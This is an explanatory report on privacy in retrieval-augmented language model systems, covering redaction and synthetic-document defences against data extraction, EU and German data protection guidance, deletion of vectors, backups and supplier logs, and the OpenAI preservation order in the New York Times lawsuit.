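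How much redaction reduces an answer's usefulness depends on whether the answer needs the removed detail. *Redakto* (2026), which presents a redaction tool for language model users, found no substantial loss of usefulness in most cases. In the earlier MemJoin tests of agent memory, however, masking personal values sharply reduced the number of completed tasks. The hospital should check that its tool keeps the age and weight limits in a dosing rule.

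### Replacing documents with synthetic ones

Zeng and colleagues' method, SAGE, rewrites each document instead of masking parts of it. A language model identifies from a few samples which kinds of information matter, such as symptoms and treatment. It extracts this information from every document, and another model writes a new text from it. A privacy checker then compares the new text with the original and reports any problems to a rewriter. The two repeat this until the checker finds nothing more to remove.

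The researchers sent 250 extraction prompts to each of two stores, one of medical dialogues and one of Wikipedia text mixed with personal details from Enron emails. The table shows how many pieces of targeted private information GPT-3.5 revealed. They tested answer quality with another model, Llama 3 8B. The last column gives the overlap in wording between its answers and the real doctor's replies, on a scale from 0 to 1.

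| Documents in the store | Items leaked, medical | Items leaked, Wikipedia and emails | Answer quality, medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.077 |
| Originals | 75 | 167 | 0.079 |
| Simple paraphrases | 42 | 28 | 0.095 |
| SAGE before the privacy check | 12 | 3 | 0.096 |
| SAGE after the privacy check | 0 | 0 | 0.094 |
| AttrPrompt, an older synthetic method | 0 | 0 | 0.067 |

The leakage results are strong, and the privacy check clearly contributed to them. The quality results are less informative. The original documents scored barely better than no documents, so this test can hardly show whether the synthetic versions kept the useful facts. The paraphrases also scored higher than the originals, which suggests that the measure rewards a certain style of writing. On four sets of general-knowledge questions, SAGE scored slightly higher than the originals on two and lower on the other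 two. AttrPrompt's result shows that zero leakage is easy to achieve if the documents no longer help.

SAGE searches the original documents and then passes the synthetic version of each match to the model. An operator therefore has to keep at least the original vectors, which also need protection. Each synthetic text also describes a single real case, so an unusual combination of symptoms could still identify the patient.

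Synthetic data can also be generated with differential privacy. Wu and colleagues tested one such method, Private Evolution, and found that it often did worse than using no documents, even with an ε of 200. They think this is because it imitates the overall character of a collection instead of preserving particular facts. SAGE preserves the facts but offers no formal privacy guarantee.

### Adding noise while the model writes

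Privacy-aware decoding leaves the documents unchanged and alters how the model chooses each token. Before choosing, the model gives every possible token a score. In *Privacy-Aware Decoding*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) first limit the overall size of these scores, so that one document can change them by at most a fixed amount. They then add random noise, which is minimal when one token scores far higher than the rest and greater when the scores are close.

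The test used 250 extraction prompts per store. On one collection of medical dialogues, the method reduced word-for-word copying by 52% with Pythia 6.9B and by 29% with Llama 2 7B. On Enron emails, the reductions were 4% with Pythia and 38% with Llama. The percentages are safer to use than the underlying counts. The paper describes the counts as numbers of prompts, but it reports 264 for Pythia on the medical dialogues without protection, which is more than the 250 prompts sent.

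In the first of these tests, adding the same noise to every token achieved most of the benefit, a 49% reduction. The researchers judged quality by how predictable the text was to a language model, which does not show whether the answers were correct. In their example, the protected answer replaces a patient's history of a curved spine from birth with general remarks about fractures and tumours.

The guarantee is much narrower than the usual one because it covers only the tokens that receive the greater noise, and the rest have no formal protection. The method also uses the private documents to decide which tokens to protect and how much noise to add. The authors acknowledge that the reported ε therefore describes the noise in a particular answer and is not a limit that holds for every possible store. A model copying a phone number from its prompt may be very confident about each digit, in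 which case the method would add very little noise.

### How researchers scored these protections

Bodea and colleagues reviewed 72 papers and scored each type of protection for relevance and maturity. Relevance measures how much attention the papers gave a protection. A paper adds 2 points if it implements the protection or gives it a section, 1 if it discusses it, and 0.5 if it only mentions it. The reviewers then rescaled the totals from 0 to 1, so the protection with the least attention in the table scores 0 even if some papers covered it.

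The maturity score is the average of three shares: papers that published their code, papers that tested more than one dataset, and papers that discussed deployment costs. Of the five papers that applied differential privacy to source documents, one published its code, three tested more than one dataset and none discussed deployment costs, so the score is (0.2 + 0.6 + 0)/3 = 0.27.

| Protection | Papers | Relevance | Maturity |
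|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymising source documents | 10 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Access control | 8 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Running the model locally | 8 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Differential privacy for source documents | 5 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic data | 1 | 0.12 | 0.67 |

Maturity measures how thoroughly researchers documented their work, not how well a protection works. Synthetic data has the highest score in this selection because a single paper published its code and used several datasets. Access control scores 0.17 because its eight papers earned 4 of the 24 available marks. Papers on retrieval often recommend access control without testing it experimentally, which lowers the score even though organisations have used logins and permissions for decades.

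## The German regulators' guidance on retrieval systems

Some of the protections described so far are legal duties. In its October 2025 guidance, Germany's Datenschutzkonferenz applied the GDPR's principles to retrieval systems one by one. It found that retrieval makes several duties easier to meet because the operator controls the store, but the legal problems of the language model remain.

Ideally, all the facts in an answer come from the documents and the model supplies only the wording, but the regulators acknowledge that systems do not always achieve this. They assume that one controller runs the entire system on its own premises. They note that further issues can arise when different companies run parts of a system, but do not work through them. A hospital that rents its vector database therefore needs other sources to work out its supplier's duties.

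The guidance covers only systems that use embeddings, and it does not treat feedback stores separately. It shows how the authorities that can impose fines interpret the law, though courts don't have to follow it.

### Accuracy and transparency

A language model does poorly on facts that are newer than its training data or that few texts mention, including most of what an employer knows about its staff. Retrieval supplies such facts, so the Datenschutzkonferenz regards it as a way to reduce false statements about people, though it cannot rule them out.

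To get this benefit, the operator has to check regularly that the documents are current and complete. It should remove page numbers and headers before indexing, use an embedding model trained on the documents' language, and split the text so that each chunk makes sense alone. Suppose a doctor writes in a clinic letter that she suspected a stroke, and in the next sentence that a scan ruled it out. If a chunk ends between the two sentences, the assistant could report a stroke that the patient never had.

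Models sometimes answer from what they learned in training even when a document contradicts it, so the regulators suggest a standing instruction to answer only from the documents. They are sceptical about adding a web search because an operator must check that outside data are accurate, suitable and lawful to use, and web search results usually don't meet those requirements.

Retrieval improves transparency when the assistant lists the passages it used, because a user can then trace a false statement to its source. But the list does not show how the model turned those passages into an answer, and nobody can explain why a chunk received its particular vector.

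The people described in the documents also have a right to know how the operator uses their data. The regulators advise against loading documents from unknown or untrustworthy sources, partly because the operator could not give people this information.

### Confidentiality and purpose

Operators can apply familiar controls to a store, such as separating departments' data and restricting access by role. The Datenschutzkonferenz concludes that a retrieval system may even handle health data and criminal records if it meets the legal requirements, because these data stay in the store unless someone trains the model on them. The model still processes them whenever they appear in a prompt, so the operator must also protect prompts and logs.

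A retrieval system can also use a smaller model, because the facts come from the documents. An organisation may be able to run such a model on its own computers and avoid sending personal data to an online provider. The guidance says operators must consider membership inference and poisoned documents, but it does not explain how to test for either.

Purpose limitation means that a controller may use personal data only for the purposes it collected them for, or for compatible ones. Access roles should therefore reflect the task as well as the person. A personnel officer who handles both sick pay and promotions may need absence records for sick pay but should not see them when working on promotions. The regulators say that staff must have the right role before they ask the system a question.

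Indexing a document may itself count as using it for a new purpose. A doctor writes a clinic letter to treat a patient, while embedding the letter makes it searchable by meaning and prepares it for a language model. The guidance tells operators to check whether embedding still serves the original purpose but does not give a general answer. An index that helps the treating team find its own letters stays close to that purpose, but one that lets the whole hospital search them is harder to justify.

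Retrieval also creates a new threat to purpose limitation, because the model may link data from the store with data it memorised in training. For example, a personnel file might say that Jonas Reuter has been on leave since March, and the model's training data might include a news story about the trial of a Jonas Reuter that spring. In an answer about staffing, the assistant could connect the leave to the trial, even if the file and the story are about different people. The story could also influence the answer without being mentioned, so a reader might not notice the link.

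Operators usually don't know which personal data a model contains. The regulators want them to look for effective measures while designing the system, but they don't name any for this problem. Replacing names with placeholders before the text reaches the model, as MemPrivacy does, would remove the most obvious link to a person.

### Minimisation and storage limits

An operator decides which documents to index, so it can leave out files that the assistant doesn't need. The Datenschutzkonferenz also expects the operator to remove or anonymise unnecessary personal data while preparing the text. These steps don't reduce the personal data inside the language model. A smaller model may have memorised less, but it raises the same legal questions, and the operator should document why that model suits the task.

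A retrieval system can also increase the amount of data in use. The law firm Osborne Clarke's commentary on the guidance, *LLMs with Retrieval-Augmented Generation Technology* (2025), recommends retention limits for logs and retrieved text as well as for documents.

Each entry in a vector database has its own address, so the operator can delete it when its retention period ends. The guidance treats this deletion as ordinary database work. That is accurate for the entry itself, but copies elsewhere make erasure harder in practice.

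### Lawfulness and the model's past

The operator needs a legal basis for embedding and storing personal data as well as for generating answers. Many companies rely on legitimate interests. This basis applies only if the company has a legitimate interest, the processing is necessary for it, and the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh it.

If an assistant would fail the third step without retrieval, the Datenschutzkonferenz says the operator can examine whether retrieval reduces the risks enough for it to pass. Only measures that go beyond existing legal duties count. Osborne Clarke suggests that more accurate answers and visible sources can be enough, but the GDPR already requires accuracy, so it may count for less than the firm suggests. An unconditional right for employees to keep their files out of the index would more clearly go beyond existing duties.

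The guidance says that adding a document store does not change the fact that a model was trained unlawfully, and that high requirements apply to anyone who wants to use such a model. Embedding models can also be trained unlawfully, so an operator has to check both the language model and the embedding model.

For the details, the German regulators refer to *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. According to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*, the consequences of unlawful training depend on the circumstances, and the opinion considers three scenarios. In the first, the developer also uses the model. In the second, another organisation uses it, as with most retrieval operators. In the third, the developer makes the model anonymous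 before anyone uses it.

An operator in the second scenario has to assess whether the developer trained the model lawfully. The operator can rarely inspect the training data, but it can ask for documentation and check whether a court or regulator has found a violation. A hospital that never asks for documentation would find it hard to defend its choice of model.

### Individual rights

People can ask what data an organisation holds about them, have errors corrected and, in many cases, have the data deleted. According to the Datenschutzkonferenz, these rights apply to prompts, answers, source documents and the vector database whenever they contain personal data. An operator can normally fulfil such requests in each of these places.

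The regulators call the problem largely unsolved for the language model. If the model has memorised a false claim about somebody, the assistant may repeat it even after the operator corrects the document. The operator can still correct stored answers and add a reliable document, but it cannot promise that the claim is gone.

### Corrections as a separate use of data

A feedback store adds a new purpose to those of the document store. The hospital uses Mrs Keller's age and weight to treat her, but it would keep her case in a shared store to help treat other people. Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists factors for judging whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one, including the link between the two purposes, the context in which the controller collected the data, the data's sensitivity, the possible consequences and any safeguards.

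The legal argument for storing the full case is weakest on necessity, since the general dosing rule might help colleagues just as much. If the store held only the rule, most of the legal questions about Mrs Keller would not arise.

Her case would also need an exception under Article 9, which generally prohibits the use of health data. One exception covers medical care and the management of health services by staff bound by professional secrecy. It clearly fits her own treatment, but it is less certain that it extends to a shared store of old cases. Legitimate interests are not among the exceptions, so a company cannot rely on them alone for health data. A public hospital generally can't use them at all for its public tasks.

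Users disclose health data in free-text boxes without being asked. An employee who mentions chemotherapy in a question about annual leave has not given explicit consent for the employer to store that information and use it to answer other people's questions. The employer should put a warning beside the text box, remove such details before saving anything, and keep raw questions out of the retrievable store by default.

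Article 13 requires an organisation that collects data from someone to give them a notice covering the purposes, the legal basis, the recipients, the storage period and their rights. If the notice mentions only answering questions, the operator must inform users before reusing their questions. Article 14 gives a similar right to people named in someone else's correction, with exceptions such as when informing them would take disproportionate effort.

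The employer needs to tell experts, in a separate notice, whether it will use their corrections to assess their performance. If it won't, it should switch off reports that sort corrections by author. Consent is a poor legal basis for this processing because employees can rarely refuse their employer freely.

Article 88 of the GDPR lets EU countries set more specific rules on employee data. In Germany, works councils have a say over technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. A feedback store that records who wrote each correction could well be such a system, even if the employer only intends to use it to improve the answers.

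### Guidance for the EU's own institutions

On October 28, 2025, eleven days after the German guidance came out, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) issued *Generative AI and the EUDPR* (2025) for the EU institutions it oversees. This guidance covers generative AI in general, under a regulation that closely resembles the GDPR but has different article numbers.

Only one sentence in the document's main text covers retrieval, but it is more concrete than the German guidance on attacks. It says that institutions using retrieval need to test whether the system leaks personal data from its knowledge base. The extraction experiments suggest a useful test, in which a tester plants invented records in the store and then tries to recover them with both ordinary-looking questions and direct requests to copy text.

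The EDPS is cautious about consent. If someone withdraws it and the institution has no other legal basis for using their data, it must stop using the data and delete them. An operator that relies on consent for a feedback store therefore has to record where each correction came from, so that it can find every correction that resulted from that person's questions.

In one example in the guidance, a person asks an institution for copies of past conversations with a website chatbot. The institution replies that it keeps none after 30 days and did not use them to train the model. An operator with a feedback store could give the same reply in good faith and be wrong, because a question from a deleted conversation might still be stored in a correction.

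In another example, an employee complains that a personnel chatbot gives false information about their employment history. The institution finds no such error in its databases and at first says it cannot correct the answer. The employee then sends the full conversation, and the institution adds an instruction that stops the chatbot from repeating the claim. An instruction about a named person is itself personal data, so the institution should limit who can see it and delete it when it is no longer needed.

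EDPB Opinion 28/2024 deals with models rather than stores. It says that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and that authorities should decide case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, according to the EDPS's summary, the chance of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining them through questions, must be insignificant. A model might meet this test, but a store built to return personal data on request could not meet a similar one.

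An operator therefore needs the opinion to judge the model it buys and the German guidance to judge the documents it adds. Neither the opinion nor the guidance covers the supplier that stores the vectors.

### Vectors held by a supplier

A hosting company might argue that it holds only numbers and cannot identify anyone. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar argument in *EDPS v SRB*, decided on September 4, 2025. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular collapsed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on possible compensation. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, but had not told them it would do so.

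The Court of Justice of the EU's *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025) sets out three findings:

1. An opinion is necessarily linked to the person who holds it. The regulator did not need to examine the comments' content, purpose or effects to show that they related to their authors.
2. Data under a code are not personal data for everyone in all cases. They may be anonymous for a recipient that cannot identify the people behind them.
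3. The duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on what the collecting organisation knows when it collects them. The SRB therefore had to inform the authors whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

The judgment's reasoning applies fairly well to vectors, although the case did not concern them. Under the first finding, a clinician's correction relates to the clinician even if it describes no patient. Under the third, a hospital that plans to send vectors to an outside host must include the host in its notice, because the hospital can link the vectors to its patients and staff.

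The second finding usually won't help the host. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft published in July, explain that a company working on a controller's behalf must judge whether data is personal from the controller's perspective. Otherwise, controllers could escape the GDPR by outsourcing. If a retailer sends customer records to an agency for analysis and can identify the customers, the records are personal data for both. Similarly, a vector host that follows the hospital's instructions is a processor of personal data, even if it cannot read the vectors.

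The assessment changes if the host acts independently, for example by using the vectors in its own research. The EDPB gives the example of a hospital that sends coded patient records to a research institute, which decides for itself how and why to use them. The institute assesses the data from its own perspective, considering the means of identification it is reasonably likely to use.

Embedding inversion makes it risky for such a company to claim that vectors are anonymous, especially vectors of short texts. A company that sells both an embedding model and a vector database already has most of what the attack requires. The claim would be more plausible for noisy vectors of long texts if the company had no access to the embedding model. Even then, the claim may not hold for long, because AI is expected to make identifying people faster and cheaper, according to the draft guidelines discussed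 in LexBlog's *EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

The draft offers three tests of anonymity: whether anyone can isolate a person's record, link it with other data, or infer something about the person. Searching the vectors for a statement about a named patient may well allow such an inference. Data that fails one test may still be anonymous, but the company must investigate further. The wording could still change, since the public consultation ran until October 30, 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

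### Proposed changes to the definition

In its Digital Omnibus package of November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data. According to Jones Day's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2025), information would count as personal data only if its current holder could identify the person. This could have given vector hosts a stronger argument that the GDPR did not apply to them.

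The EDPB and the EDPS objected to the proposed wording in a joint opinion. They wanted the law to say what personal data are instead of what they are not, and warned that the wording would probably increase legal uncertainty, as IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reports.

Member states also opposed the change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their negotiating position on October 21, 2026. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).

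Negotiations on the final text cannot begin until the European Parliament has agreed on its position. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to the *Data Privacy Ranking* of the campaign site GDPR-Omnibus. For now the old definition applies, and an operator should not sign a hosting contract that depends on a narrower one.

### Compliance steps in order

For the hospital's store of corrections, the main duties could follow this order:

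1. List the data (Article 30). The record should cover documents, vectors, logs, caches, ratings and corrections. For each, it should state the purpose, the groups of people concerned, the recipients and, where possible, a deletion date.
2. Choose a legal basis for each use (Articles 6 and 9) and write the notices (Articles 13 and 14). Answering a question, checking quality and reusing a correction are separate uses.
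3. Carry out an impact assessment before launch (Article 35). This is mandatory for health data on a large scale. If a high risk remains despite the planned safeguards, the hospital must consult the data protection authority (Article 36).
4. Sign a contract with each processor (Article 28). The contract must bind the supplier to the hospital's instructions, require secrecy and security, and provide for the return or deletion of data at the end. It should name vectors and backups explicitly and forbid the supplier to use them for its own purposes.
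5. Set access roles (Articles 25 and 32). The roles should reflect both the person and the task, and apply to corrections as well as documents.
6. Set retention periods (Article 5) for raw questions, patients' cases and general dosing rules.
7. Prepare for requests from individuals (Articles 12 and 15 to 22). The hospital normally has one month to respond. Staff need a way to find someone's data in entries that other people wrote.
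8. Plan for breaches (Articles 33 and 34). The hospital must notify the authority within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely. It must also tell the people affected if the risk is high, and its processors must report breaches to it without undue delay.

The hospital should draft its access roles and retention periods during the impact assessment, because the assessors cannot judge the risk without them. It will probably have to revisit the first step too. Osborne Clarke cites a paper in which the EDPB's pool of experts warns that personal data can end up in log files by accident, and that prompts can reach external databases without the operator knowing how long they stay there.

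If the assistant shows Mrs Keller's case to a colleague who has no right to see it, that unauthorised disclosure of personal data is a breach, even without an outside attacker. The hospital has to record it and decide whether it must notify the authority.

### The contrast with US health privacy law

The main health privacy law in the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), applies to health insurers, most healthcare providers and the companies that handle patient data for them, known as business associates. The GDPR covers nearly every organisation that uses personal data, so the two laws treat the same store quite differently.

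| Question | GDPR | HIPAA |
|---|---|---|
| Does it cover an employer's personnel assistant? | Yes | Generally no |
| When does it stop protecting data? | When identification is no longer reasonably likely | After removal of 18 kinds of identifier, or when an expert finds the risk very small |
| Does it cover a host that cannot read the data? | Yes, if the host works for the controller, according to the EDPB's draft | Yes |
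| Can a patient have data deleted? | In many cases | No general right |
| How soon must a hospital report a breach? | Within 72 hours, to the authority | Within 60 days, to the patients |

The two laws reach a similar result for hosting companies. The US health department said in 2016 that a cloud company storing encrypted patient records is a business associate even if it doesn't have the decryption key. A company that holds vectors made from patient records would struggle to argue that it has fewer duties.

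HIPAA and the GDPR differ more on anonymity. Under HIPAA's list, a hospital must remove names and exact dates but may keep a patient's age up to 89. A correction about a woman of 84 who weighs 52 kg and takes apixaban could pass, unless the hospital actually knew that someone could identify her from it. Under the GDPR, the hospital must consider whether a colleague at the heart clinic could reasonably recognise her, and one who treated her last week probably could.

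## Deletion requests, retention terms and the OpenAI preservation order

The Datenschutzkonferenz treats deletion from a vector database as routine because each entry has its own address. This works if the operator knows the address. But a retrieval system also makes copies that have a different identifier or none. Some of these copies are stored on a supplier's servers, where the supplier's terms and sometimes a court determine how long they are kept.

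### Tracing one request

Suppose Mrs Keller learns that the hospital's assistant has been using her case and asks the hospital to delete her data from the assistant. The hospital has to keep her clinic letter in her medical record, but the assistant uses a separate copy, filed as document L-4471. The hospital agrees to delete that copy and everything made from it.

The system cut the letter into three chunks and made a vector from each. The first clinician pasted a paragraph of the letter into a correction, C-208. When the colleague asked about the frail man of 86, the system retrieved C-208 and cached its answer. A developer later exported 300 real questions and answers, including those of both clinicians, to a spreadsheet for testing new versions. The hospital rents its language model, so the supplier received every prompt. A backup runs each night.

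An administrator now searches each system for "L-4471".

| Copy | Does the search find it? | What else could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Letter in the assistant's folder | Yes | Her name |
| Three chunks and their vectors | Yes, if each chunk carries the document's identifier | Her name, in chunks that mention it |
| Correction C-208 and its vectors | Only if the correction records its source | Her name |
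| First clinician's conversation log | No | Her name |
| Colleague's conversation log | Only if the log lists what the system retrieved | Her age and weight, if the answer repeated them |
| Cached answer | Only if the cache records the passages behind it | Her age and weight |
| Test spreadsheet | No | Her name, in one of the two rows |
| Supplier's copy of the prompts | No | The supplier's own request number |
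| Backups | Not without opening them | Their dates |

The search finds the letter and the chunks, so the deletion can look complete. But the system will still retrieve C-208, which includes Mrs Keller's age and weight, the next time someone asks about apixaban for a frail patient.

A search for her name finds C-208 and the first clinician's log. It misses misspellings and also the colleague's answer, if that mentions only "a woman of 84 who weighs 52 kg". The administrator could embed a description of her case and look for similar entries. That may find paraphrases, but a similarity search returns the closest entries even when none are about her, so a person has to read the results. If that person finds nothing about her, some of her data may still be in the store.

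The delete command also has to remove every part of a database entry, which the Datenschutzkonferenz's glossary describes as a chunk, its tokens and its vector. If the tokens remain, software can turn them straight back into text.

The deleted letter can also return to the index if the assistant copies new files from the medical records every Sunday, because it may treat the original as new and index it again under another number. To prevent this, the hospital needs a list of records that the import must skip.

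### Recording where each item came from

To reach the copies that the search misses, the system has to record the parents of each item, meaning the items it came from. Let P(d) be the set of parents of item d, and let D be the set of items to delete, which at first contains only the letter. The system adds d to D whenever

P(d) ∩ D ≠ ∅

and repeats this until a round adds nothing new. For Mrs Keller's letter it would go like this:

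1. The first round adds the three chunks and C-208.
2. The second adds the vectors, the colleague's log entry and the cached answer.
3. The third adds the spreadsheet row that the developer copied from the colleague's log.
4. The fourth adds nothing, so the search stops.

It never reaches the first clinician's question, because the clinician typed the question before anyone attached the letter. Each item therefore also needs the patient numbers of the people it concerns. Software can fill these in when a clinician asks a question with a patient's file open. Otherwise it has to detect names, which it sometimes gets wrong.

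Deleting every linked item can remove too much. The general dosing rule also came from C-208, but it contains nothing about Mrs Keller, and deleting it would deprive everyone of useful advice. The hospital could remove that link once a reviewer has confirmed that the rule describes no patient. A cached answer based on five passages is easier to handle, since the system can delete it and generate a new one when somebody next asks.

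For the record to work, a new version of a letter must keep the old document number and add a version number. Otherwise, no one will be able to look up the parent document of the earlier version's chunks. Exports must also include the identifiers, because automatic searches don't reach a spreadsheet on a developer's laptop.

The record itself needs protection. Anyone who can read it can see which patients appear in which corrections, even without opening the corrections.

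### Entries that stay on the disk

A delete command can target the right entry and still leave its data in place for a while. Qdrant, an open-source vector database, marks deleted entries instead of removing them immediately, to avoid slow disk operations during queries. Queries ignore the marked entries until a process called the vacuum optimizer removes them by rebuilding the segment, the part of the database that holds them.

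If a database waits for deletions to accumulate before it cleans up, a single patient's data may stay on the disk for a long time. Suppose it rebuilds a segment of 5,000 entries only when a fifth of them are marked as deleted. Deleting C-208 and the three chunks marks four entries, which would stay on the disk until the hospital had deleted another 996 from the segment. An operator should find out what starts the clean-up in its own database and whether an administrator can force one.

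Like some vector databases, Vertica, a database for analysing large tables, marks data as deleted without removing it. According to Vertica's *Deletion marker mergeout*, the database keeps these marks in containers called delete vectors, which are unrelated to embeddings, and merges small containers into larger ones. Merging reduces the work of tracking the marks but doesn't erase the data they refer to, so deleted records may still be stored after a maintenance job finishes.

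Marking an entry as deleted is enough for most purposes, because the assistant can no longer retrieve it. But the mark does not protect the entry from someone who copies the disk, as an intruder could have done using the Chroma flaw that HiddenLayer disclosed.

Deleted data remains in backups until they expire. If the hospital keeps each nightly backup for 35 days and deletes Mrs Keller's data on March 1, the last backup containing it, from February 28, expires on April 4. Editing old backups is difficult and can damage them, so it is usually more sensible to let them expire. But if a server fails on March 20 and the hospital restores the February 28 backup, her entries return. The hospital should keep a list of deleted identifiers, without names, and use it to delete those entries again after every restoration. It has to store the list outside the backup, or the restoration will overwrite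 it.

### What the supplier keeps

The supplier of a rented model may log the prompts it receives, including the retrieved passages. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) describes the company's retention terms as of June 2025 and lists which products a court order affected at the time. In the table, "API" means the connection through which customers' own software uses OpenAI's models.

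| Product | Ordinary terms | Did the order apply? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | OpenAI removes a deleted chat within 30 days | Yes |
| ChatGPT Team | Each user controls retention; OpenAI removes deleted or unsaved chats within 30 days | Yes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | The customer's administrators control retention; OpenAI removes deleted chats within 30 days | No |
| API | OpenAI removes inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days | Yes |
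| API with Zero Data Retention | OpenAI never logs inputs or outputs | No |

Consumers could choose in their settings whether OpenAI used their chats to improve its models. By default, OpenAI did not train on business customers' data. These terms cover training and don't specify how long a copy of the data exists.

A summary of OpenAI's privacy policy from July 2026 by the terms-tracking site ConductAtlas also gives 30 days for deleting personal data on request, with exceptions for legal requirements, security, fraud and financial records. The deletion process doesn't cover content that OpenAI has already de-identified and separated from an account for training. Separating a chat from its account makes it harder to tell who wrote it, but also removes the link OpenAI would use to find the chat after a deletion request.

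### What a rating can send

Rating an answer can start a much longer retention period: for example, Anthropic may keep the entire rated conversation for five years.

Suppose the clinician had used Claude directly, with the clinic letter attached, and clicked thumbs-down because the dose was wrong. The feedback covers the whole conversation, not just the answer the clinician meant to judge, so it includes any part of the letter that the answers quoted. Mrs Keller has no account with Anthropic and didn't click anything. When the hospital later deletes the letter from its systems, Anthropic still has the conversation.

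Who receives a rating depends on who runs the feedback button. In an assistant that the hospital built on an API, the hospital's software receives the rating and doesn't have to pass it on to the supplier, though the supplier still gets the prompts under its ordinary terms. In the supplier's own app, the supplier receives the rating. Some products, such as Microsoft's Copilot Studio, fall between the two, so an employer should check their rating settings.

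A promise not to train on business data therefore doesn't necessarily cover rated answers, and an operator should read the feedback clause of its contract separately. If the terms are too broad for private documents, the operator can switch off the supplier's feedback button and offer its own form. The form needs to store only a score, the answer's number and a short reason chosen from a list.

### The order to keep deleted chats

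OpenAI's 30-day terms have an exception for data it must keep by law, and a US court order triggered that exception in 2025. The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using millions of its articles without permission, and other publishers later brought similar cases. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence that it reproduced their articles.

On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT and API output logs it would otherwise delete, and to store them separately until further notice. Simon Willison, a software developer, pointed out that this included supposedly temporary chats and paying customers' API outputs.

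OpenAI asked the judge to reconsider, arguing that it already kept tens of billions of conversations, that the deleted ones would add nothing, and that keeping them disregarded its users' privacy. The judge refused in her May 16 *Order* (Wang, 2025), partly because nobody had shown that deleted chats resembled the rest. At a hearing in January, she had described a user who uses ChatGPT to get around the newspaper's paywall, hears about the lawsuit and deletes the evidence.

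The objection is that deletions could bias a sample of the remaining chats. If users delete 100 of 1,000 chats, and copied articles appear in 20 of the deleted chats and 9 of the others, a sample of the remaining 900 would give a rate of about 1%, but the true rate is 2.9%. Wang did not decide whether anything like this had happened, and invited both sides to propose either a way to find out or a narrower order.

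The preservation order applied to ChatGPT Team and the ordinary API, even though both are products for organisations. OpenAI said that the court clarified on May 27 that ChatGPT Enterprise was excluded. A court could have included Enterprise chats, because they were stored. Zero Data Retention offered firmer protection because there was nothing to preserve.

If a hospital had been using the ordinary API that June, OpenAI would have kept the colleague's exchange about apixaban beyond the usual 30 days, even if the hospital had deleted it from its own store. OpenAI said it held such data in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could access, and only to meet legal obligations. That reduces the risk of misuse, but the data still exist, and a later order could require OpenAI to disclose them.

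### How the order ended

OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025. The parties agreed to the terms in the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on October 9 in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York.

OpenAI must still keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It must also keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to nearly 90 listed web domains, most of them news sites, wherever the requests come from. OpenAI would normally have become free that autumn to delete a preserved exchange from a German hospital, but not one from an American hospital.

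In its October 22, 2025 update, OpenAI said that the data it still held was limited user data from April to September 2025, and that it would not hand this data to the Times or the court "at this time".

### The chats that the publishers received

The later disclosure orders concerned a sample of other chats. The publishers had asked for 120 million and accepted 20 million as a first step. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the sample covers December 2022 to November 2024 and excludes temporary, deleted and Enterprise chats. It therefore consists of chats that consumers had left in their accounts, not the deleted chats preserved under the May order.

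OpenAI resisted handing over the whole sample, but National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that on January 5, 2026, the district court upheld the orders to produce it. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says the company removed or masked private information and limited the publishers' ability to copy or print the chats. It also says Wang and the Times both relied on Anthropic's willingness to produce five million conversations in another case. Courts may therefore ask other suppliers for chats.

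The first version showed how hard it is to redact text at this scale. In their later motion for sanctions, the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) say that OpenAI used an AI tool to make over 19 billion redactions. That is an average of about 950 per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on January 22, 2026, but the publishers say it still hid some of their own names and web addresses, which they needed for their searches.

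In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million, and to agree with the publishers on how to de-identify them, according to the order quoted by the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these logs predate OpenAI's filter against reproducing protected texts.

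OpenAI had described the larger set in court as copies of conversations drawn from the same data as the 20 million. These copies resemble the hospital's test spreadsheet, but on a much larger scale. A user who deleted a chat had no way of knowing whether it stayed in such a set.

### The dispute over what OpenAI deleted

On July 9, 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for hiding and destroying evidence (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). They allege that OpenAI kept deleting chats after the May 2025 order, that over a million of the 20 million selected conversations disappeared before delivery, and that OpenAI replaced them with others.

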